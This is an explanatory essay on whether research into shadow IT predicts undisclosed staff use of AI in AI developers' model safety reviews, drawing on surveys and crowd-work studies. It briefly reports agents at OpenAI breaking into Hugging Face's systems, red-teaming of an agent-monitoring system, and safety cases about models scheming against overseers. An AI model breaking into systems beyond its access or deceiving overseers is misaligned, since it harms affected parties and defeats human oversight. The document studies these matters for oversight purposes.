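# Undisclosed staff use of AI in model safety reviews: what shadow IT research predicts about AI developers

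## What shadow IT is and how a model's safety is reviewed

Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that staff use for work without the IT department's approval or knowledge. Researchers have studied it since the early 2000s, and with the spread of chatbots they have begun to study shadow AI, in which the unapproved tool is an AI system. Companies that develop AI models may have a related problem. Before they release a model, some staff test it for dangerous abilities, and others check the results and the argument that the model is safe enough. Any of them could let an AI model do part of this work without telling the people who rely on the resulting evidence, which would be undisclosed use. It is an open question how far research on shadow IT can predict such use.

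### Shadow IT and shadow AI

*Shadow IT*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2023, gives the everyday example of an employee who keeps work files in a personal cloud account to open them on another device. The employer's risk management probably does not cover that account, and the IT department cannot protect data it does not know about. The NCSC stresses that such employees are rarely malicious and that most are trying to get a job done.

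Some definitions of shadow IT require that the IT department hasn't approved the technology, and others that it doesn't know about it. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 scientific publications and emphasized secrecy. They distinguished shadow IT from business-managed IT, which a business unit runs itself with the IT department's knowledge. A finance team that buys its own forecasting software has business-managed IT if it tells the IT department and shadow IT if it doesn't.

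In the typical case of shadow AI, an employee pastes text from work into a public chatbot. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, call this the first wave. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), as do the coding assistants that many programmers now use. Canale and Soulis's second wave consists of agents, software in which an LLM repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out. An agent on an employee's laptop can run commands and change files with that employee's privileges, so an unapproved agent can do much more than receive pasted text.

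### The steps of a safety review

In a safety review, reviewers check test results, and the argument built on them, before a decision on a model. In its full form, that argument is a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The public mostly sees the outcome in a system card, where the developer reports the model's tests and the decision on its release.

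Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its review steps in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic had to decide whether level 3 was enough for the new model or its abilities required level 4.

Three specialist teams (biology, cyber and the newly formed Takeoff Intel) tested the model for specific capabilities. They worked on several snapshots from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, and counted every snapshot's scores in the final assessment. The evidence came partly from automated tests, and partly from outside experts and uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a task.

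A tester could hand work to an LLM at several points in a safety review. One is writing and repairing the code that runs the tests, and Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used Opus 4.6 itself for part of this. Another is grading the answers. Grading a laboratory protocol takes judgement, unlike grading a multiple-choice test, and the results of the biology trial for Opus 4.6 included the number of critical errors in participants' work. If a grader asked a chatbot which errors were critical, readers could not tell from the published score.

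Reviewers also examine transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test or in training. There are usually far too many for people to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports that experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, while the company used repeated automatic summarising to inspect more than a million from training. Anthropic disclosed this, but a tester with a few hundred transcripts and a deadline could also summarise them automatically and never mention it.

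**Writing the report.** The specialist teams summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report. Drafting is the task that most office workers would recognise handing to an LLM, and it matters in a safety review because the draft determines which results come first and how firmly the conclusion is stated. The wording mattered a lot for Opus 4.6 because the model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds that Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out level 4 on automated AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. An employee could also have used an LLM to help with a survey answer, and a reader of the card couldn't tell.

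**Criticism.** A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, then independently reviewed and criticised the report. A reviewer on such a team could paste the report into an LLM and ask for its weak points, or have it write the whole critique. Anthropic has openly tried something similar. For the Opus 5 card, its staff gave another model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussion channels and a near-final draft of the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). They asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. They called the exercise experimental, published the prompt, and presented the result as a supplement to their own assessment. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a section with the same title in its contents.

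**Decision.** The report and the criticism went to two named officers, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decided on release under level 3. The company also consulted outside experts on the final results. The officers, too, could have asked an LLM for a summary. A larger problem is that they decide last and rely on other people's work. If a tester used an LLM to grade the answers and a critic used one to look for flaws, the officers would learn of it only if someone had recorded it.

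Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering all its models, which it expects to do every three to six months. Each system card then explains how a new model changes that overall assessment. Internal critics still take part in the review. For its April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic gave its Stress-Testing Team the passages it had removed from the public version and asked reviewers to comment on the removals.

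A Capabilities Report says what a model can do, while a safety case must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the fuller form. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain threshold. This case would identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues preferred the title "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it met a level fixed beforehand. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the work and saw evidence beyond what the report contained. Both endorsed its estimate of the risk but raised doubts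 about parts of the argument and evidence.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings" in a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme (to pursue hidden aims while deceiving its overseers). The reviewers attributed these problems more to the state of the field than to the company. They also expected outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest among the people who write safety cases. These benefits depend on the reviewers having done the thinking themselves, and someone who reads only the finished critique has to trust that they did.

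### Three kinds of undisclosed use

Employees can leave an AI model out of their description of their work in different ways, and which findings about shadow IT apply depends on how they do it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What the employee does | Example in a safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved tool | Uses an AI model that the employer has not approved | A tester pastes transcripts into a personal account with another company's chatbot |
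| Forbidden purpose | Uses an approved model for a task that the rules exclude | A critic has the company's own agent write a critique that the rules reserve for a person |
| Missing record | Uses an approved model for a permitted task and leaves it out of the record | A tester lets the company's model grade answers, as the rules allow, and reports the scores as if a person had graded them |

Only the use of an unapproved tool is shadow AI in the strict sense. The taxonomy that Klotz and colleagues extend separates "unofficial IT" from "misuse of official IT" and places shadow IT under the former. Using an approved tool for a forbidden purpose fits the misuse category well enough. Using an approved tool for a permitted purpose without recording it fits neither category. Some definitions of shadow AI are wider. The NCSC's 2026 warning, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow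 AI Creates New Security Risks*, covers AI outside an organisation's approved "systems and processes", and a forbidden purpose could count as a breach of process. Even under that definition, most research on shadow IT did not set out to study employees who follow every process but leave their AI use out of a report.

Undisclosed use also differs from shadow IT in who doesn't know about it. Shadow IT is unknown to the IT department, whereas undisclosed use is unknown to the people who rely on the safety evidence, including internal critics, the officers who make the decision, outside evaluators, and readers of the system card. An IT department might have a complete log of every prompt a tester sent to the company's model while the officer who approves the release doesn't know that the tester sent any.

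For this reason, forbidden purposes and missing records probably matter more at AI developers than unapproved tools do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. An employee with a leading model on a work laptop and a manager who encourages its use has less need for an unapproved tool. Some employees will still prefer a competitor's product, so unapproved tools do not disappear. But a search for unknown software will not detect a tester who uses the approved agent to grade answers, because that traffic looks like everybody else's. Encouragement may also make staff feel that leaving such use out of a report is trivial. People rarely report that they used a spell-checker, and someone who has an LLM open all day may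 start to think of it the same way.

Letting a model write the critique counts as use for a forbidden purpose only if the developer has a rule against it. If the developer also doesn't require staff to record AI use, an employee who keeps quiet about it hasn't broken any rule. The use is still undisclosed, and the officer who reads the critique doesn't know that a model wrote it.

A usable record of AI use can be short. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, has a two-paragraph statement on AI use. It lists the three Claude models involved and the four tasks they assisted with, including a first-pass classification of 710 commitments and a blind second classification of 249 disputed ones. It also states that the author settled every disputed item by checking the original texts. From this, a reader can tell where a model could have introduced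 a mistake and who could have caught it. A similar sentence or two beside a table of test scores would disclose AI use that would otherwise go unrecorded.

### The lack of direct evidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure undisclosed staff use of AI in safety reviews at AI developers, and searches of the preprint literature found none. The absence of studies is weak evidence either way about whether such use occurs, because a developer could publish the same system card whether its staff never used AI this way or did so every week.

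The closest outsiders have come is two visits, which Charnock and colleagues describe. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working on an incident in which the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both visits concerned the behaviour of agents and the controls on them, not whether employees had left AI use out of a safety review. The evaluators at OpenAI did disclose their own AI use. They said publicly that there was so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

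A direct study would have to compare what staff asked of their tools with what they wrote in the review, and the developer holds both sets of records. Charnock and colleagues propose longer stays in which evaluators could interview staff and read agent logs and test results. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators with this kind of access. It might be enough to study undisclosed use, but Charnock and colleagues give priority to agent monitoring, restrictions on agents, and model alignment rather than undisclosed use.

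For now, the evidence is indirect and has to come from other settings. Surveys of office workers, the conduct of peer reviewers at scientific conferences, and official documents drafted with AI can show that people conceal their use of AI, and sometimes under which rules. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens at Anthropic or OpenAI. Conference reviewers, for example, judge technical claims against a deadline much as a stress-testing team does, but reviewing is not their main job, and the conference does not give them an AI model and urge them to use it. Findings about them apply to safety reviews only to the extent that these differences do not change the reasons for concealment.

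## Studies of shadow IT: why staff do it, how it is found and what follows

Before 2016, researchers studying shadow IT mostly asked why employees turn to it. Since then, more have asked how organisations should manage it. Klotz and colleagues, who noticed this shift, covered both questions in their review of 107 publications. They searched six databases for work published between January 2000 and August 2018, then found over half of the publications by following references and authors. Forty-five of the publications were case or interview studies, and only 16 were quantitative, including five experiments. The research is therefore good evidence of the reasons that employees and managers offer, but much weaker evidence of how common shadow IT is or how much each reason contributes.

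### Why employees turn to shadow IT

Klotz and colleagues sorted the causes into enablers, motivators and missing barriers. Enablers make shadow IT possible. Cloud software is one, because a department can start using it without installing anything or asking a technician.

Motivators give employees a reason to want shadow IT. The two most common, each reported in 41% of the publications, were official systems that don't do what the work requires and an IT department that is out of step with the rest of the business. Some employees, for example, faced extensive documentation requirements even for a small pilot project.

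A missing barrier means that staff lacked something that might have stopped them, such as a rule or knowledge of the rule. In one study the review covers, four of nine organisations had no policy on shadow IT. In another, 80% of the employees who broke IT standards did not know they were doing so.

Workload and colleagues matter too. *Understanding Shadow IT usage*, a survey of 345 employees in Nigeria, links work overload to strain and to the use of shadow IT. Respondents to the online survey in *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention* were more inclined to use shadow IT if they expected it to be easy and to improve their performance, and felt that people around them favoured it.

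Employees can also act outside the rules while using approved software. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, one participant described staff who used approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. This resembles using an approved AI model for a forbidden purpose in a safety review, except that the employer may never have forbidden what these staff did.

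Better official tools may not prevent shadow IT, although most of these causes suggest that they would solve much of the problem. One study in the Klotz review compared people who used a shadow system with people who did not, and the two groups rated the official system equally useful. The study concluded that improving the official system would probably not keep employees from using another one.

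### Benefits and risks

A third of the publications mentioned productivity gains, and the same share mentioned security or privacy risks. Klotz and colleagues also list innovation, flexibility, user satisfaction and easier collaboration among the benefits. In one company, employees built a web platform that combined construction drawings, order scheduling and cost calculations for sales staff and engineers. The IT department had not planned it, and it met a specialised need that a large standard system would probably have missed.

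A homemade system escapes the usual risk assessment. It may also hold different figures from the official system, duplicate work another department has already done, or stop working when the one employee who understands it leaves. One of the reviewed studies found experimentally that data compiled with shadow IT lost credibility. This finding has some relevance to test scores meant to persuade other people.

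Employees and IT staff see these risks differently. In another study from the review, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of ten business managers did. An employee who breaks a rule may therefore sincerely believe that the risk is small.

According to Klotz and colleagues, business-managed IT can offer similar benefits to shadow IT while reducing some of the risks, because the IT department can assess a system it knows about. By the same reasoning, an organisation can avoid much of the harm from a hidden tool without giving up the tool.

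### How much goes unseen

Klotz and colleagues open their review by stating that chief information officers, who head IT departments, "vastly" underestimate the extent of shadow IT. Canale and Soulis quote this as the review's conclusion, but Klotz and colleagues took it from an article on the trade site CIO.com and did not test it. Their figure that 80% of employees use unapproved software also comes from the trade press.

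Other evidence for the claim is suggestive, but it comes from surveys run or sponsored by companies that sell IT services or software, which have an interest in such results. *Exploring the Shadows* (Györy, Cleven and colleagues, 2012) cites a survey, sponsored by the IT service provider Unisys, in which IT departments misjudged the number of employees using consumer devices for work by nearly 50%. When the software vendor Iru surveyed IT professionals, only 18% said they had full visibility into the apps that employees used, and nearly a third acknowledged major blind spots.

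All the administrators in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (2026) were generally aware that instructors used unapproved apps. Seven had even recommended such apps, often because the official platforms did not meet a niche need. This doesn't refute the claim that IT heads underestimate shadow IT, since managers can know that something happens and still misjudge how often. But it shows that managers can tolerate supposedly hidden use and even take part in it.

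### How employees justify breaking the rules

Most employees who use shadow IT accept that their employer needs security rules. In 1957, the sociologists Sykes and Matza proposed neutralization theory to explain why people break a society's rules even though they are committed to them. According to the theory, people use justifications that let them break a rule without feeling that they have done wrong. The University of St. Gallen project *Insights into Understanding Employees' Compliance with IT Security Policies* applied the theory to shadow IT, where a typical justification is that no real damage will result.

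That justification is called denial of injury. An employee who denies responsibility blames circumstances or a superior, and one who appeals to higher loyalties argues that finishing the job matters more than the policy. Employees use the defence of necessity when a deadline is tight or they seem to have little choice. In the "metaphor of the ledger", good conduct counts as credit, so an employee who usually follows the rules feels entitled to an occasional exception. A tester who had carefully documented fifty safety evaluations might feel entitled to leave the use of a chatbot out of the record of the fifty-first.

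Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees from four organisations to test whether such justifications predict behaviour. The metaphor of the ledger predicted both the intention to use shadow IT and actual use. The finding on actual use is more valuable, because people do not always do what they say they intend to do. Even so, it is easier to show that a justification and a behaviour occur together than to show which came first, and some employees may find their justification only after they have got used to the software.

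If employees can excuse a violation in advance, the threat of punishment should have less effect on them. Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2013), in *Don't make excuses! Discouraging neutralization to reduce IT policy violation*, argue from earlier research that such neutralization often influences employees more than sanctions do. The survey in *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention* likewise found that factors related to sanctions had no influence on the intention to use shadow IT. Silic and colleagues, however, found that both deterrence and neutralization affected shame, so a sanction might still work on an employee who would be embarrassed to be caught.

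Rules alone do not stop everyone. In the study of educational institutions, 22 educators who knew about their institution's policy admitted breaking it by using shadow IT, and 107 had received institutional warnings about the risks. But only three administrators said that shadow IT was strictly prohibited; 13 decided case by case, and the rest were unsure. The study therefore offers more evidence about warnings and loosely enforced policies than about a firm ban.

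Staff may have nothing to excuse if no rule forbids what they do. Magunduni (2019), in *Justifications for the Implementation of Shadow IT Solutions by Functional Departments*, interviewed 13 employees at the South African office of a multinational petroleum company. The company let departments set up their own software as long as they told the IT department, which could then check it for risks and compatibility. Most interviewees used no neutralization technique. Those who did mainly denied responsibility or injury, or appealed to higher loyalties. Staff at an AI developer with no clear rule about recording AI use might likewise have nothing to justify to themselves.

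### How organisations find shadow IT

Surveys and interviews can reveal behaviour that leaves no technical trace. For *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (2024), van Acken, Jansen and colleagues invited about 2,000 employees at the Dutch branch of a large professional services company to take an anonymous survey in 2023, and analysed 450 responses. They asked about cloud services, self-installed applications, self-made solutions such as spreadsheets, and personal devices. Respondents across departments and ranks reported using each type.

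Follow-up interviews with 32 employees showed how people thought about the risks. The researchers distinguished four cautious mindsets and six risk-taking ones, and found that employees combined them. Many knew about significant risks but did not act on that knowledge. A laptop scan could not have revealed this. But survey results depend on who chooses to answer, whether they recognise their own behaviour as shadow IT, and whether they trust the promise of anonymity.

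In a software inventory, the IT department scans employees' devices and compares the installed programs with those it has approved, so it can find shadow software that employees haven't disclosed. Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT – A View from Behind the Curtain*, analysed one organisation's database of shadow software and identified the kinds employees used most, which included utility tools and applications for handling content.

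The company that van Acken and colleagues studied regularly checked software against a blocklist and emailed employees about violations. But a blocklist catches only software already on it, and an inventory of installed programs misses services that run in a web browser. Neither method shows what employees used the software for.

Spending records can reveal services that nobody installed. Some respondents to Iru's survey discovered unapproved tools in expense reports or monthly reconciliations, and some teams learned of them only when a supplier asked for a company-level payment. These records reveal tools only after staff have started using them, and they don't show free accounts or any subscriptions that employees pay for themselves.

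Network logs can show that a device contacted a particular service, when it did so and roughly how much data it sent. They usually do not show the content of encrypted traffic, and they do not cover personal phones on mobile connections. Klotz and colleagues also warn that employees may bypass technical monitoring. Detectors for AI agents, such as the one Canale and Soulis built, look for traces on the device itself.

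Klotz and colleagues add two ways to find shadow IT through the IT department's ordinary work. Help-desk staff may receive a question about a system they have never heard of, and a review of how the company's systems fit together may turn up one that is missing from the plans. They also mention that employees may come forward to get help if the IT department offers support for such systems.

IT departments discover many hidden systems by accident, when somebody needs their help with a reorganisation, a change to the company's main software, or a breakdown that the business unit cannot fix alone. These events are more likely to expose systems that are large, long-lived or faulty. A tool that works well and that one employee uses occasionally could go unnoticed for years.

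### What happened to 27 shadow systems after discovery

One research team followed the story past the moment of discovery, in a study of 27 shadow systems that Canale and Soulis cite. The team conducted 35 interviews with 29 people, mostly in 2015 and 2016, including users, developers, IT managers and consultants. All the organisations had their headquarters in Germany or Switzerland. From the interviews the researchers wrote a profile of each system and recorded which of four things had happened to it:

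- The organisation phased out four systems without replacing them.
- It replaced 11 with another system.
- It kept four and transferred responsibility to the IT department.
- It kept eight under the management of the business unit that had created them, now with the IT department's knowledge.

The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that tended to occur with each outcome. They recorded whether a system had technical faults, such as an outdated platform, and social faults, such as dependence on one employee or an unreliable supplier. They also recorded how widely people used it, whether its task mattered to the organisation, how strict the IT policy was, and whether the business unit and the IT department trusted each other. They kept only combinations found in at least two systems, which left six combinations covering 22 systems.

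| Outcome | Systems | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Phased out | 3 | Technical and social faults, narrow use, unimportant task, relaxed policy, no trust |
| Replaced, without trust | 5 | Technical and social faults, narrow use, a task that still mattered, relaxed policy |
| Replaced, with trust | 4 | Technical and social faults, narrow use |
| Continued under IT management | 3 | No serious faults, wide use, important task, strict policy, no trust |
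| Continued under business management, wide use | 2 | No serious faults, important task, relaxed policy, no trust |
| Continued under business management, narrow use | 5 | No serious faults, important task, relaxed policy, no trust |

Quality largely determined whether a system survived. The organisations dropped or replaced systems that had both technical and social faults, and kept systems that had neither. A recycling company, for example, had fitted its trucks with an onboard computer that used satellite positioning to plan routes. The platform soon became outdated, the consultant had quoted an unrealistically low price, and the software supplier went bankrupt. The company phased the system out. It postponed a replacement because it did not consider the task important enough and was about to introduce a much larger system.

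Strict policy made the clearest difference to systems that worked well. A medium-sized bank discovered a widely used system that performed well and automatically delivered market data to its business units. Under the bank's strict policy, the IT department took it over. At another bank, the marketing department had its own customer database, which also worked and was widely used. That bank had a relaxed policy, and the marketing department kept control even though the IT department wanted more of it. The two banks represent combinations of conditions that differ only in how strict the policy was. Together, these combinations cover only five systems, so the pattern is no more than plausible.

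Trust, by contrast, seems to have mattered more to whether a system's creators cooperated than to whether the system was replaced. At an IT service company, an employee had built a database for planning the company's IT projects, and its chaotic structure contributed to serious planning failures. Managers involved the employee in building the replacement rather than treating them as a culprit, so the new system benefited from the knowledge behind the old one. The researchers concluded that business units need to trust the IT department if they are to accept a replacement. But five of the systems in the table were replaced without trust, and the researchers called some of these cases a "hostile takeover".

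The sample probably favours memorable cases, because the researchers asked about systems that interviewees considered critical or revealing. It also includes only systems that people were willing to discuss, and most are described by just one person. The researchers recorded what happened to the systems but not to the employees, so the study cannot show how often discovery led to discipline.

### Control-oriented and user-driven governance

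Some organisations try to prevent shadow IT, while others try to make use of it. Györy and colleagues compared ten Swiss and German organisations, interviewing the head of IT or another senior manager at each and examining internal documents. They did part of the research in the interest of Salesforce, which sells web-based software that departments can adopt with little help from IT, so they may have been readier to see the advantages of employees choosing their own tools.

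Under the control-oriented approach, the IT department decides which technology employees may use and enforces the decision, aiming for efficiency and low risk. An official at a government body said it had laid off two people that year for seriously violating security policy by installing their own software. This approach requires the IT department to anticipate what everyone will need, which is hard for a small department. One car industry company had 80 users for every member of the IT staff.

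User-driven governance lets employees choose their tools and gives them much of the responsibility for using them safely. Only one of the ten, a university department, applied it to nearly everything. Its head of IT called shadow IT the department's main source of innovation, but said the approach required skilled, responsible users and expensive security for the shared systems. Györy and colleagues doubted that it would suit a large organisation.

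Several organisations mixed the two, which Györy and colleagues call a user-oriented approach. A bank let employees bring their own devices but strictly controlled software. Even organisations that favoured control made exceptions for small things. Nine of the ten kept software under the IT department's control, but only one did the same for scripts, the short programs employees write to automate their work. An AI developer could likewise give staff wide freedom in research but tightly control their use of AI in safety reviews.

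Györy and colleagues did not measure which approach leaves an organisation with less shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues generally prefer controlled permission to a complete ban, because they expect a ban to harm motivation and innovation, but they say a strict ban may be more reasonable for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. *Shadow IT – A Systematic Literature Review* (Raković, Sakal and colleagues, 2020), which examined 77 publications, reports wide agreement that organisations need to manage shadow IT somehow, but no single solution that works everywhere.

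### Five predictions for an AI developer

If undisclosed AI use in safety reviews follows the pattern of shadow IT, the following predictions should hold at an AI developer. Someone with access to its staff and records could test each one.

1. **Extent.** Undisclosed use occurs across the teams that take part in safety reviews and at all levels of seniority. The officers who decide on a release estimate it to be lower than confidential surveys and usage records indicate.
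2. **Causes.** It is more common where staff find the approved way of doing a task slow or unsuitable, where workloads are heavy, and where colleagues do the same. Most of the staff involved want to get their work done and intend no harm, and those who know they are breaking a rule often justify it by their otherwise good conduct.
3. **Effect of bans.** After a ban, some staff who know about it continue to use AI without disclosing it. Offering a good approved alternative reduces such use more than increasing the penalties does.
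4. **Detection.** No single method finds most cases. Confidential surveys and interviews reveal use that inventories, spending records and network logs miss, and some cases come to light only through a breakdown or a reorganisation.
5. **What follows discovery.** The developer keeps uses that work well and serve an important task, and brings them under central control if its policy is strict. It stops or replaces uses that are technically faulty and also depend on one person or an unreliable supplier.

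## How many people hide AI use at work, and why

Survey estimates of the share of employees who hide their AI use range from about a fifth to three fifths. Much of this range comes from differences in the questions, since someone who is usually open about using AI may still have hidden it once. Studies of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, have compared the AI use that workers admit to with signs of actual use. They suggest that many users don't admit it, even when researchers promise that an honest answer won't affect their pay.

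### What employees admit in surveys

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The University of Melbourne team surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, using online panels that broadly matched each country's adults by age, gender and region. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but the university researchers designed and analysed it.

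Of the respondents, 32,352 had jobs. Those who used AI at work answered a series of questions that began "At your work, how often have you…" on a scale from "never" to "very often".

| Behaviour | Rarely | Sometimes or more often | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 13% | 31% | 44% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 16% | 39% | 55% |
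| Avoided revealing their use of AI tools | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 24% | 42% | 66% |

The last column includes people who had done something only once. An employee who let a colleague believe an email was all their own work would count towards the 61%, and so would one who hid AI use in a financial audit. The question also doesn't specify who was unaware of the AI use or whether that person needed to know. The 61% is therefore a poor guide to undisclosed use in safety reviews, where someone relies on the evidence. It could also be too low for what it does measure. Gillespie and colleagues warn that some respondents may have understated behaviour that looks bad, even though they answered anonymously.

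Among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI, 67% reported breaches such as putting company information into a public AI tool, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, which would fit the prediction that some staff keep using AI after a ban. But an organisation may also ban AI because its staff were already misusing it, and the figure may be lower where there is no policy because staff have none to break. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

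Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless use of AI (a moderate correlation of 0.31). This fits the prediction about heavy workloads, but it doesn't show that strain came first.

People may be especially unwilling to admit using AI for important work. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which both sell AI products. In that survey, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Most people who work on a safety review would consider it an important task.

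Another vendor, the workplace software company Atlassian, ran a newer survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers in April and May 2026. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% had used AI in the previous month, and nearly 80% were entirely transparent about it with managers and peers. These results don't show that concealment fell from 61% to about 20%, because Atlassian asked how openly people generally share their AI use, while the Melbourne team asked whether they had ever avoided revealing it. The two surveys also covered different countries and occupations.

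*From Frontier to Shadow AI* comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which has no software to sell. Its researchers interviewed 32 leaders at 27 operators of critical infrastructure between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common, and one estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Another admitted using it to prepare a technical report. The remaining organisation had observed none, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

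These are only impressions, but they bear on two of the predictions. Senior people are predicted to underestimate undisclosed use, but several of these leaders assumed that nearly everybody did it. The participants also said that shadow AI persisted after their organisations introduced approved tools, although a good alternative might still reduce it.

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. The sample included 1,000 people from a general range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. In the general group, 69% mentioned the social stigma that can come with using AI at work. One fact-checker, who had said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process".

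Some of the 69% may have mentioned stigma and still be open about using AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many people hide it. Anthropic recruited the participants through crowd-work platforms, and people who agree to discuss AI with an AI may be unusually comfortable with it. The interviews are better evidence that stigma gives people a reason to hide AI use than of how many do so.

Of the participants, 65% described AI's main role in their work as assisting them, and 35% as doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of conversations with Claude, the split was 47% assisting and 49% doing tasks. The two groups of users differed, which may explain part of the gap. But if people tend to overestimate their own share of the work, a tester could disclose AI use in good faith and still understate what the model did.

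### Crowd workers whose use researchers could check

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract, recorded their keystrokes and examined the summaries. They trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on summaries that ChatGPT produced, then ran it on 46 new summaries from around 1 June 2023.

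The classifier attributed between 33% and 46% of the summaries to an LLM. The lower figure counts only those it rated at least 98% likely to be synthetic, and the higher one counts everything above 50%. The researchers checked it against five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and it had labelled all five as human. The full sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval around the higher figure is wide, from 31% to 61%. The instructions did not mention AI, so these workers are more like employees who don't record permitted AI use than employees who break a ban.

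The follow-up introduced a ban. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 720 workers on Prolific, a platform that many academic researchers use. They divided the workers into nine groups of about 80, varying whether they asked workers not to use an LLM and whether they put obstacles in the way. Afterwards they asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. Four of the groups show what happened:

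| Condition | Use estimated by the classifier | Use that workers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request not to use an LLM | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Direct request, and abstract shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request, and copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

Directly asking workers not to use LLMs, combined with an obstacle to using them, cut estimated use by almost half. The request alone barely changed estimated use, but far fewer workers admitted using an LLM. The groups were small, and the gap between estimated and admitted use was narrower where there were obstacles, so the exact numbers are only weak evidence. Even so, Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures may make people more reluctant to admit use afterwards. They also ran stricter checks, which caught 31 workers who finished implausibly fast or pasted leftover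 text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of those workers admitted using an LLM.

If staff at an AI developer behaved the same way, a ban on AI in safety reviews could make reported use fall steeply while actual use hardly changed. A manager who saw only the reports would think the ban had worked.

Three years later, those percentages are out of date, and newer studies show how much such figures depend on the platform and the task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected LLM use when a participant copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted it. At least one of these signs appeared in 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests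 that some may have been working together.

Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI and told them that their answer would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said they had. Nobody on Prolific did, including those whose copying and pasting had revealed it. But when the researchers asked another group of 50 on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it. Asking people not to use AI can therefore work quite well with some people on some tasks, though answering a few questions about drones is also much less tedious than summarising a medical abstract.

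The most direct evidence comes from a July 2026 survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, reported in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). About 500 of the workers answered a plain question on whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% of those said yes.

The rest took part in a list experiment, in which they saw several statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which. Only some workers' lists included the statement about AI, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of workers it applied to. That estimate was 14.2%, too close to 11.3% to show that secrecy made workers answer more honestly.

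Sehgal and colleagues then obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 other workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. They looked for conversations that took place during a study and supplied part of an answer. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT this way at least once. Such help appeared in only 1% of the 408 workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

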